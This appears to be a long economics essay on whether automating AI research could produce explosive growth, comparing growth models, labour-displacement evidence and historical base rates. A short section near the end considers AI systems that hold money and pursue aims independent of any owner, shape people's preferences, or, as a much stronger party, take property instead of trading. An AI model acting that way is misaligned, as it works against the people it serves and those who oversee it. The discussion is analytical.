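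Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80 percent for one in which AI expands chip production. It supports these estimates with qualitative arguments.

Investment creates another feedback loop. Suppose machines do a share *a* of production and a share *b* of research, with σ at 1. A 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output by 1/(1 − *a*) percent, because a richer economy also builds more machines. The extra machines raise research effort by *b*/(1 − *a*) percent. Growth accelerates if *b*/(1 − *a*) is greater than 3.1.

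Capital's share of income today is about 40 percent, so even fully automated research gives only 1.67. Machines would also have to do 68 percent of production, or 76 percent of both production and research. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, capital's share reaches only 55 percent by 2030. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

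### Models that share the theory and disagree

Korinek and colleagues use Jones's equation, and in their model faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. Because their research budget grows only as fast as GDP, a 5 percent gain in GDP raises TFP growth only from 1.00 to 1.05 percent a year. They attribute the small effect to physical tasks that hold research back.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that AI helps research only as much as it helps the average industry. A software laboratory has few physical tasks, so it would gain far more than a construction firm, but the model treats their costs alike. New ideas in the model also don't improve AI, so any gain from AI that improves itself has to come through the cost savings that the researchers assume for 2030. The result is therefore poor evidence against a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the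 research that improves AI.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. Growth stayed fairly steady through most of the twentieth century while that process continued, so this premise alone gives no reason to expect explosive growth. In their framework, a singularity becomes possible when automation extends to the production of ideas, and whether one occurs depends on how far it extends.

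*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

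This result depends on σ. The researchers follow Zeira and set it at 1, which rules out weak links, as they explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the work in World Commerce Review. If AI does a quarter of research tasks and gets 1,000 times better at them, research effort rises 5.6-fold at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, it rises by only 33 to 74 percent, depending on whether the people who did those tasks can move to others. Davidson and his co-authors accept that such bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also find that if the feedback is only just strong enough, output may take many decades to take off.

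Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines semi-endogenous growth with a model of how computing power produces better AI. Investment buys computing power, which together with better algorithms allows AI to automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model also includes the costs of adjusting quickly to new investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model surges more easily than they expected, and that the gains would justify much larger investment in AI than firms make today. These results depend mainly on the assumption that enough computing power can automate the remaining tasks. If some tasks needed something else, such as patients for a drug trial, the feedback between investment and automation would weaken.

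The same economists get opposite results when they change a premise, so the disagreement is not between rival schools. Anton Korinek is an author of both the paper in which research adds less than 1 percent and the one that reaches a singularity in six years. Charles Jones helped write the chapter with Aghion, the scenarios paper with Korinek, and the paper with Tonetti on how weak links slow an explosion. A forecast from any of these models is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for its premises.

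### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five conditions for AI to produce double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years, and argue that all five have to hold.

Explosive growth requires automation to be fast and to reach the whole economy. Binder answers doubts about its reach by arguing that robots will proliferate once AI can do people's cognitive work. But even without robots, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does 30 percent of all work. That scenario requires AI to spread faster than any survey so far shows, so the objection that automation will be too slow is stronger than the objection that it won't reach enough of the economy.

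Explosive growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what gets automated. US statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of recent spending, so something that becomes almost free soon counts for little. If everything that AI doesn't automate grows by 2 percent a year, then for the whole economy to grow by 15 percent, automated products would need 27 percent of spending if they grew by 50 percent a year, and 46 percent if they grew by 30. Advocates of fast growth can answer that the automated products don't have to be the same every year. If AI keeps taking over new tasks, as Davidson and his co-authors assume, new products replace those that have become too cheap to matter. This works only if automation keeps up its pace, so it depends on the previous condition.

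Growth depends on people buying the output and firms investing to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's blog, describes how output could shrink even though the economy could produce more. If most people lose their income and the owners of AI already have all they want, demand falls, and firms cut production and investment.

The best reply is that owners who don't want more goods can still spend on building more machines, which counts as GDP. So far they are doing so. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. But the paper adds that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in step with this spending. Investment can replace consumer demand for a few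 years, but investors eventually need customers.

Another condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. Binder notes that the threat is serious enough that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. However, damage that stays the same from year to year lowers the level of GDP but not its growth rate. To cut growth from 15 to 10 percent for several years, the share of output that attacks destroy would have to rise by roughly 5 percentage points each year. Defenders can use AI too, so this looks like the weakest of the five objections, unless governments respond by restricting AI.

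The last condition is that AI automates research and so makes technology grow explosively. Davidson and his co-authors make the best case that this could happen, since their simulation needs full automation only in software and very little elsewhere. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from research. Most of it comes from moving existing work to AI and adding capital. A few years of double-digit growth therefore don't require this condition, although growth that fast would be hard to sustain without it.

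If each of the five conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. This understates the chance of fast growth, because one of the conditions isn't necessary and the others tend to hold or fail together. Rapid automation, for example, gives firms a reason to invest. Still, the calculation shows why a forecast shouldn't be judged by its most plausible step.

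### The bet

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which he and four others agreed to on X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Imas is not part of the bet.

The fast-growth side wins the bet if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 within a year, it would have grown by 18 percent, but the bet would not count that growth. The terms also count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

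At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth pays on average if its probability is above 20 percent. The odds are only a rough guide to what the two sides believe, partly because an extra dollar is worth less to someone in an economy that has just grown by 15 percent. The bet's growth threshold also doesn't match the essay's claim. Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely, so growth of 12 percent a year from 2030 to 2033 would contradict their claim, but Moll would still win the bet. Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would be close to the threshold, because its 15 percent is growth in total GDP and growth per person would be lower.

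### Do estimates from human researchers apply to AI?

The estimate of 3.1 comes from a century in which people did the research. Coey doubts that an equation estimated from that period will still hold once AI does the research. Whether the equation holds depends on which part of it changes.

If good ideas are scarce, they are scarce for AI too, so estimates of φ from human research may carry over. Research effort, R, clearly behaves differently, because it can grow without universities training more people. λ could be lower if a thousand copies of one system all try the same approach, or higher if they share results immediately and waste less effort than a thousand competing laboratories. Estimates based on data about human researchers cannot settle which.

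Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The simulation by Davidson and his co-authors assumes that AI does all software research, so it describes a possible future even for Anthropic. But if Claude's share rose as much in the next year as it did in those six months, the assumption would no longer be far off for software.

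Mathematics is the clearest test case for research that needs no laboratory. The LessWrong analysis found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. These problems had resisted generations of mathematicians, so ideas in the field were hard to find, but a large enough increase in research effort overcame that difficulty.

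These results don't show that 3.1 is too high, because a coefficient of 3.1 and a huge jump in R would produce the same burst, followed by a slowdown as the remaining problems got harder. Distinguishing this from a lower coefficient would take several more years of results, along with data on the computing power used to produce them. The effect on GDP is a separate matter, because few of these proofs lead directly to a product.

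Research that needs experiments has changed less. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

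If researchers who work 40 hours a week save seven of them and spend all that time on more research of the same kind, their effective effort rises by 21 percent. In the ideas equation, with a coefficient of 3.1, TFP would then be about 1.8 percent higher after ten years and 6.4 percent higher in the long run. If the saved hours only add to the backlog of experiments, the gain is close to zero until someone builds more laboratories or automates the experiments.

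## The premise that displaced workers find other work

The gains in most forecasts depend on what people do after AI takes over part of their work. When an AI system takes over an accountant's tasks, the economy still gets the accounts, and it also gains a site manager if the accountant takes that job instead of staying unemployed. Forecasters usually assume that people eventually find other work, for reasons taken from labour economics and trade theory: new tasks appear, workers change occupation, and everyone keeps a comparative advantage in something. They also count AI as capital rather than labour, which determines who receives the income it earns.

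### New tasks for people

Machines have been taking over work for more than two centuries, yet most adults of working age still have jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this by reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people do better than machines. In a 2024 study of US census job titles, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found that about six in ten people employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. New titles emerged faster where inventions added to what an occupation could offer, and more slowly where they automated its work. Since 1980 much of the new work has been in well-paid professional jobs, which are now among the jobs where people use AI most.

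Counting job titles doesn't show whether new tasks make up for lost ones. In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of both from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers. They removed the part of each change that wages and prices could explain, then counted the remaining falls as displacement (lost tasks) and the remaining rises as reinstatement (new tasks). Gunn's summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, reports that reinstatement was as large as displacement from 1947 to 1987, and total pay per head of population grew by 2.5 percent a year. From 1987 to 2017, displacement was much larger and reinstatement much smaller, and pay per head grew by only 1.33 percent a year, with hardly any growth after 2000.

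The reinstatement ratio of 0.5 in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario matches this later period. The ratios of 0.25 in their substantial scenario and 0 in their extreme scenario are suppositions.

The ratio of 0.5 may be too low for a model that counts every automated task, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's method records only the net change within each industry. Suppose one industry automates ten tasks and creates six, while another automates two and creates five. People lose 12 tasks and gain 11, so the ratio of gained to lost tasks is 0.92. The method would record a loss of four in the first industry and a gain of three in the second, a ratio of 0.75. Netting lowers the measured ratio whenever fewer tasks are created than automated overall.

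For a forecast to 2030, 0.5 could also be too high, because it is an average over 30 years, in which firms had time to find new work for people. In the scenarios, each new task appears at the same time as the automation it offsets, and a cognitive worker fills it immediately. Cognitive workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up 62 percent of US workers.

The table shows how much the model's results change with this ratio in the extreme scenario, where AI does 27 percent of the economy's work without a person. The calculations assume that workers can change jobs without delay. All figures except the labour share are changes from an economy without AI.

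| New tasks per automated task | Labour share | Average wage | GDP | Cognitive jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (extreme scenario) | 45% | +6% | +43% | −23% |
| 0.25 | 50% | +12% | +34% | −16% |
| 0.5 (1987 to 2017) | 55% | +16% | +26% | −10% |
| 1 (1947 to 1987) | 66% | +22% | +11% | −1% |

With the ratio from the early postwar decades, even the extreme scenario would raise the labour share above its current 60 percent and leave almost everyone in the same kind of job. GDP moves in the opposite direction because each task that passes to machines draws in more capital, while new tasks in this model don't increase the variety of things the economy can make. Someone who thinks new kinds of work are valuable in themselves therefore has more reason to distrust the GDP column than the others.

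Whether the historical ratio holds for AI depends on why people got the new tasks. One possible reason is that earlier machines could do only the job they were built for, which would no longer apply if an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as a person. Another is that customers and employers want a person to decide, supervise or take responsibility, in which case part of the premise would still hold. The record since 1947 isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because until recently no machine could learn new tasks the way a person can.

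### Changing occupation

Even where other jobs exist, displaced workers need time to get them. Economists describe this with search-and-matching models, in which unemployed workers fill vacancies at a limited rate. Korinek and colleagues divide the economy into cognitive occupations, where AI displaces workers, and all others, where demand for workers grows. They have to set a value for how easily workers move from one group to the other.

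The discount for searching outside one's own field comes from 2010 to 2019 data in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Of the unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, 19 percent found it outside cognitive work, which gives odds of 19/81, or 0.23. Of the unemployed workers from other occupations who found a job, 11 percent moved into cognitive work, which gives odds of 11/89, or 0.12. Each of these odds equals the discount multiplied by how fast the other group is hiring relative to one's own. Multiplying the two odds cancels the hiring rates and leaves the square of the discount, so the discount is √(0.23 × 0.12), or 0.17. This means an unemployed cognitive worker's search for a job outside cognitive work is 17 percent as effective as a search within it.

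The 2010s were a good time to change occupation because US unemployment fell for most of the decade and people who lost office jobs were not competing with millions of others who had just lost the same kind of job. The modest scenario uses 0.17 anyway, while the other two reduce it to 0.08 and 0.04.

The 0.08 discount has some support in the data. Unemployed sales and office workers took a job outside cognitive work 28 percent of the time, but managers and professionals did so only 10 percent, which implies a discount of about 0.09 for them. The 0.04 discount relies on the argument that moving to a different kind of work gets harder when a large group searches at once for jobs that don't exist yet. In the researchers' survey of US adults, the median respondent expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three in normal times, which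 converts to a discount of 0.064.

The harsher scenarios also assume that employers outside cognitive work advertise new jobs faster, which helps displaced workers. Each month, these employers advertise a tenth of the extra jobs they need in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and half in the extreme one.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
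| New tasks per automated task | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Discount on searching outside one's field | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

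In the substantial scenario, jobs elsewhere offset about two thirds of the cognitive jobs lost since mid-2026. In the extreme scenario they offset less than two fifths, and overall unemployment exceeds its peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

Several simplifications make these results too optimistic about displaced workers. In the model, people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, whereas studies of earlier layoffs find that people who get new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. The model also leaves out the jobs lost when unemployed people spend less. It may overstate the unemployment rate, because everyone who changes jobs has to pass through unemployment, although many people in the past entered or left the labour force instead. However, when people give up looking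 for work, the unemployment rate falls without making them any better off.

Korinek and colleagues don't report what happens if only the discount changes, but their tests of other inputs show that its effect depends on how fast pay adjusts. In the baseline, cognitive wages move halfway each year toward the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6 percent, lower than today, but cognitive wages would be 42 percent below their path without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, wages would be 2.8 percent above that path and unemployment would be 24 percent. A forecast that nearly everyone will find work can therefore be correct even if workers earn far less than they would have without AI.

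These premises also affect incomes more than output. In one variant, AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it does 90 percent of its work alone, creates no new tasks and leaves people with the 0.04 discount, while capital is scarce. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher in 2030, close to the 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario. But total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, and keeping cognitive workers' income on its earlier path would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

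### A job for everyone, at some wage

The usual argument that people would still have work if AI became better than them at every task comes from David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes every good more efficiently. The more efficient country has limited time, and an hour it spends on one good can't be spent on another, so the other country can specialise in whatever it is least bad at.

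An AI server might design 10 machine parts or answer 50 customer letters in an hour, while a person might design a tenth of a part or answer 5 letters. The server is 100 times as fast at designing parts but only 10 times as fast at answering letters, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters. If server time rents for $100 an hour, each letter the server answers costs $2. A person who answers five letters an hour saves the firm $10 of server time, which it can use to design parts. The firm gains by hiring the person at any wage below $10 an hour.

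Now suppose better software makes the server 13 times as productive at both tasks, which is about one year's progress by Epoch AI's estimate of how fast AI costs fall.

| Price of server time per hour | Letters per server hour | Cost per letter | Highest wage worth paying for 5 letters an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| $100 | 650 | $0.15 | $0.77 |
| $1,300 | 650 | $2.00 | $10.00 |

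The person has the same comparative advantage in every row, but in the second row it is worth 77 cents an hour. If rent is still $1,000 a month, paying it takes 1,300 hours of work, and a month has about 730. A minimum wage above 77 cents rules out the job, as does any cost of employing someone, such as a desk or a supervisor, that exceeds 77 cents an hour. Ricardo's argument guarantees a job only if pay can fall as far as it needs to and employing people costs nothing beyond their pay.

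In the third row, firms have found so much valuable work for AI that server time costs 13 times as much, and the person's hour is worth as much as before. The value of that hour therefore depends on whether demand for AI's work grows as fast as its efficiency. When computing power is scarce, people are worth hiring because they free up servers. If firms can cheaply start another copy of the AI, hiring a person saves them only the cost of running that copy.

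### Wages tied to computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this logic to a world where computing power keeps growing. He assumes that AI can in principle do every kind of work, using machines for physical work, and that each kind takes a finite amount of computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing (such as producing energy or food), from accessory work, which doesn't (such as crafts or fine dining).

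Bottleneck work that only people do eventually becomes so scarce and expensive compared with everything else that using computing power for it becomes worthwhile. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. People can still do it alongside AI or specialise in accessory work. Weak links don't hold back growth in this economy, because Restrepo assumes that AI can do any of them.

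Output then becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU × H)

Here Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the number of people with a given skill, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power needed to do one such person's work. A is the output per unit of computing power. People in bottleneck work earn A × CEU, which is the cost of the computing power they replace. In the letters example, A is $100 an hour per server and the person's CEU is a tenth of a server, so the wage is $10 an hour. People who do only accessory work earn less than their CEU would cost, since otherwise firms would use AI for that work too.

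In the long run A and CEU settle at fixed values, so wages stop growing. Computing power and output continue to grow, and the labour share approaches zero. Restrepo argues that workers as a group still don't become poorer. If 1 percent of people moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they did before. An efficient economy can't gain from such a move, so their total wages in the AI economy must be at least as high.

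Restrepo's guarantee compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power at all, so total wages could still fall from today's level. He also points out that the argument fails if AI uses up something finite that people need too. Land and electricity are obvious candidates, and both directly affect rent and food prices, so the person earning 77 cents an hour might live as well as before only if the cost of housing fell as fast as the cost of answering letters. The guarantee also covers only total wages, so particular groups can lose a great deal.

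The timing of this future depends on how much computing power it takes to do a person's work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers in 2023. Matching eight billion brains would therefore take 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power that existed then. If computing power doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years, or less if AI needs fewer operations than a brain does. Until then, human work would make up most of the total in his formula, so the labour share's fall to zero is poor evidence for a forecast for 2030.

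Restrepo's account of the transition is more relevant to the next few years. If computing power is the scarce resource, AI takes over tasks gradually, and total wages don't fall. If know-how is scarce and computing power is plentiful, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when someone works out how to automate it. People whose work AI can't yet do earn more than the cost of the computing power that will later replace them. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues resembles this second path, with wages up by a third in the occupations that AI hasn't reached. Those higher wages would be temporary if robots could later do the work.

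### Is AI capital or labour?

Economists inherited the division between labour and capital from the political economy of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Labour is people, whom nobody owns and whose number changes slowly, while capital is owned things that firms can make more of. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, when AI does a task alone, the payment for the task goes to capital.

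Some AI safety researchers object that an AI that could learn new jobs, found companies and run them would be neither ordinary labor nor an ordinary machine. In the long run, a larger population doesn't run out of work, because the additional people also start businesses and buy things. Making more of a manufactured product usually makes it cheaper to produce, because makers gain experience and spread their fixed costs over more units. An AI that could do everything a capable adult can do would have both properties. More AI would create more uses for AI while also making AI cheaper, so its price would never settle. These researchers expect growth far beyond anything in economic history, and argue that economists who think of AI as a machine like any other rule this out without noticing.

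Economists can reply that a market can have a price at every moment even if supply and demand never stop shifting, and that growth theory studies economies that change in this way. Shortages of chips, electricity or land would also slow the process. The economist Tyler Cowen has written that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly an increase in capital and partly an increase in total factor productivity. In Restrepo's formula, computing power and people do the same tasks and their contributions add up, so total output is the same whichever of these labels is used.

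The label matters for incomes because it determines who gets paid. Counting AI's income as capital income is accurate as long as companies own AI systems and rent out their work, which is true of all AI in commercial use at the end of 2026. Treating AI as capital is less reliable for predicting how fast its supply can grow. Factories take years to build, but if better software lets the same chips run 13 times as many copies of a system, the supply of that kind of worker grows 13-fold without new investment. Some economists would therefore replace the division between capital and labor with one between hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, whether in a brain or on a chip.

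### Human consumers and secure property

The critics' second objection concerns assumptions so ordinary that modelers rarely state them. One is that output has value because people want it. If AI systems owned money and spent it on their own goals, their spending might deserve to count as consumption, and GDP could grow without making anyone better off. AI systems might also shape what people want, much as parents shape what a small child wants, and people's choices would then be a poor measure of their welfare.

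This objection weakens conclusions about welfare more than forecasts of growth. Firms that build machines in order to build more machines add to GDP regardless of who eventually benefits, and the labour share falls in Restrepo's model whether or not the owners of computing power are people. When an AI spends on its owner's behalf, the spending is still the owner's. The objection would apply in full only to AI systems with money and aims independent of any owner.

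Secure property is the more serious omission. In practice, owning shares or land means having an entry in a register that a government is willing and able to enforce. Ricardo showed that trade is better than isolation, but not that it is better than taking what the other side has, and a much stronger party may be able to take instead of trade. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing power through universal dividends, or treating computing power as a public resource. Both proposals require governments that can still collect from the owners of computing power when people's work contributes almost nothing to the economy.

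Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic risks and political economy, among other things, and they stop at 2030 largely because they don't model robots. Critics accept such narrow models if the results are reported with their limits, but complain that readers usually get only a headline number. Much of the remaining disagreement is about technology. An economist who expects AI to remain a tool for the period of a forecast has little reason to model its property or preferences, but should present the premise as a prediction about AI, not a finding of economics. Leaving out these questions probably changes little in a forecast for 2030, but it omits the main uncertainty in a claim that people will live well on dividends once their labour is worth almost nothing.

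### Jobs and pay so far

The best recent evidence on displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. It finds no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment at these firms has risen about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

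Workers aged 22 to 25 have done worse. Their number fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

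Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for occupations' education levels, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data, which include few very small firms. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data for 2026, reports a similar gap. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 3 percent in the least exposed. The fall was about 15 percent among young workers without a bachelor's degree, so a slump in the market for graduates can't be the whole explanation.

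If AI is causing part of the shortage of first jobs in the ADP payroll records, the switching rate from the 2010s is the wrong measure, because it describes people who lost one job and found another. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, new entrants to the labour force spread across occupations in the same proportions as existing workers. But a graduate whom no firm hires has no old occupation to return to and no experience to offer elsewhere, and may not be counted as unemployed if they stay in education. The ADP data do support one of the model's premises, that pay adjusts slowly, since the change so far has been in the number of jobs rather than in base pay.

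Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the much smaller effects in Denmark, below 1 percent, by linking surveys of workers in exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Their result fits the American one better than it seems to, because the Danish study mostly covers people who already had jobs, and experienced workers in the ADP data haven't lost ground either. The study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so it offers little evidence about agents that finish a project alone.

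In the US national accounts, employee pay and benefits make up about half of gross domestic income. This share is normally well below the model's 60 percent labour share because it leaves out the earnings of self-employed people, part of which economists usually count as labour income. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the labour share has already fallen from 60 to 50 percent, which would take the economy two thirds of the way to the extreme scenario.

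The two measures can still be compared by their proportional changes. If employee pay started at 50 percent of gross domestic income and fell by the same proportion as the model's labour share, it would be 49.5 percent at the start of 2030 in the modest scenario, 46.8 percent in the substantial one and 37.7 percent in the extreme one. By the same model, AI should have had only a small effect up to mid-2026. People did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work with AI, which would have lowered the labour share by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on how much of that work AI did alone and how many new tasks appeared. Any larger fall since 2024 must have other causes, unless AI does far more of the work than the usage records show.

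## Past growth rates as the starting point

Forecasters who distrust every model of tasks, research and jobs can still start from the historical record. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, so the simplest forecast is that growth will continue at that rate. Forecasters call this a base rate, meaning how often or how fast something has happened before, and they adjust it for whatever is new. When the evidence about what is new is weak, the forecast stays close to the base rate, so the choice of base rate largely determines the result.

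### Two percent a year

The case for starting from past growth rates is that the trend hardly changed while electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers arrived. Income per head fell by more than a quarter in the early 1930s and later returned to its old path. The internet raised growth only temporarily. The economist Diane Coyle writes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that the US economy was growing by roughly 5 percent a year in the late 1990s, and she credits broadband with about one point of that.

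However, the 2 percent growth rate already includes the effects of new technologies such as electricity and computers. A forecaster who adds AI's effect to 2 percent assumes that AI comes on top of the usual flow of inventions. If AI is instead the next invention in that flow, as computers once were, growth could stay at 2 percent even if AI matters as much as computers did. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that most productivity growth since 1950 came from automation fits this second reading.

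Also, the 2 percent figure is for income per head. Total GDP grew by an average of 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing faster than it is now. Forecast growth of 4 percent a year would therefore be unprecedented for income per head but not for total GDP.

### Growth that sped up

Over a longer period, growth has been far from steady. If incomes had grown by 2 percent a year from 1500 to 1800, incomes in 1500 would have been less than a three-hundredth of those in 1800, too little for anyone to survive on. Growth must therefore have been far slower before the Industrial Revolution.

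Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring theory, offered an explanation in a 1993 paper on population over the past million years. In his simplest model, every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until income per head is back at subsistence. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size:

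growth rate of n = k × n

Here n is the number of people and k is a constant. Kremer found that the equation fitted most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the regions that had started with more people had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa ahead of the Americas, the Americas ahead of Australia, and Australia ahead of Tasmania.

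In an economy that follows this equation, output becomes infinite on a definite date, so the equation has to fail at some point. It failed in the second half of the twentieth century, when people in richer countries chose to have fewer children and extra output no longer led to extra inventors. People who expect explosive growth from AI argue that the link could return, because an economy can turn extra output into computing power and run more AI researchers on it.

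Tom Davidson examined the long record of economic growth in a 2021 report on whether advanced AI could drive explosive growth. The growth economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, called the report balanced, including in its treatment of differing views of past growth. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, told a Stanford seminar in October 2025 that most economists extrapolate the steady post-war trend and set earlier centuries aside, according to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*.

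The quality of the long record is one reason for caution. Oliver Kim argues in the magazine Asterisk that long-run GDP estimates rest on fragile assumptions and fail to capture how technology transforms life. His criticism casts doubt on any precise curve fitted to the centuries before 1800, but not on the speed-up in growth.

### A forecaster in 1750 and another in 1950

Both premises can be tested on past data. Suppose two forecasters, one in 1750 and one in 1950, each know the world's population at that time and a century earlier, from Kremer's data. Each makes one forecast with a constant growth rate and one with Kremer's equation.

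| World population, billions | Constant growth | Kremer's equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 1750 for 1950 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Forecast in 1950 for 2000 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Forecast in 1950 for 2025 | 4.4 | 14 | 8.2 |

The accelerating forecast is clearly better when it starts from 1750. When it starts from 1950, it is better for 50 years, then becomes badly wrong and reaches infinity in 2041.

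Neither method would have helped the forecaster in 1750 predict incomes, because Kremer's simplest model keeps them at subsistence. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output rose by about half between 1500 and 1700 and about 14-fold between 1700 and 1950, so extrapolating the earlier rate would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

A forecaster in 1950 who assumed past growth rates would continue would have been almost exactly right about US income per head, which had grown by about 2 percent a year for 80 years and grew at about the same rate for the next 75. The same assumption would have given far too low a forecast for world output. According to Maddison's figures, it grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1913 to 1950 and by 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, while Western Europe and Japan rebuilt and caught up with the United States.

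Assuming a constant growth rate works well only while the causes of growth stay the same. The US record since 1870 is good evidence about technologies that needed people to invent and operate them. But it includes no machine that could do research, so it can't show whether AI is another such technology or a change in the causes of growth.

Forecasters sometimes use fast-growing poor countries as a third comparison. Coyle likens the 15.4 percent growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario to the pace that turned China from a poor agricultural society into a high-technology one within 25 years. The comparison understates how unusual the scenario is, since China's growth averaged below 10 percent a year over that period. China's record shows that a large economy can build factories and cities at that speed, but it doesn't show how fast the richest countries can grow, because China could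 adopt technology that already existed elsewhere.

### What 560 people expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence of how forecasters use the historical trend. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

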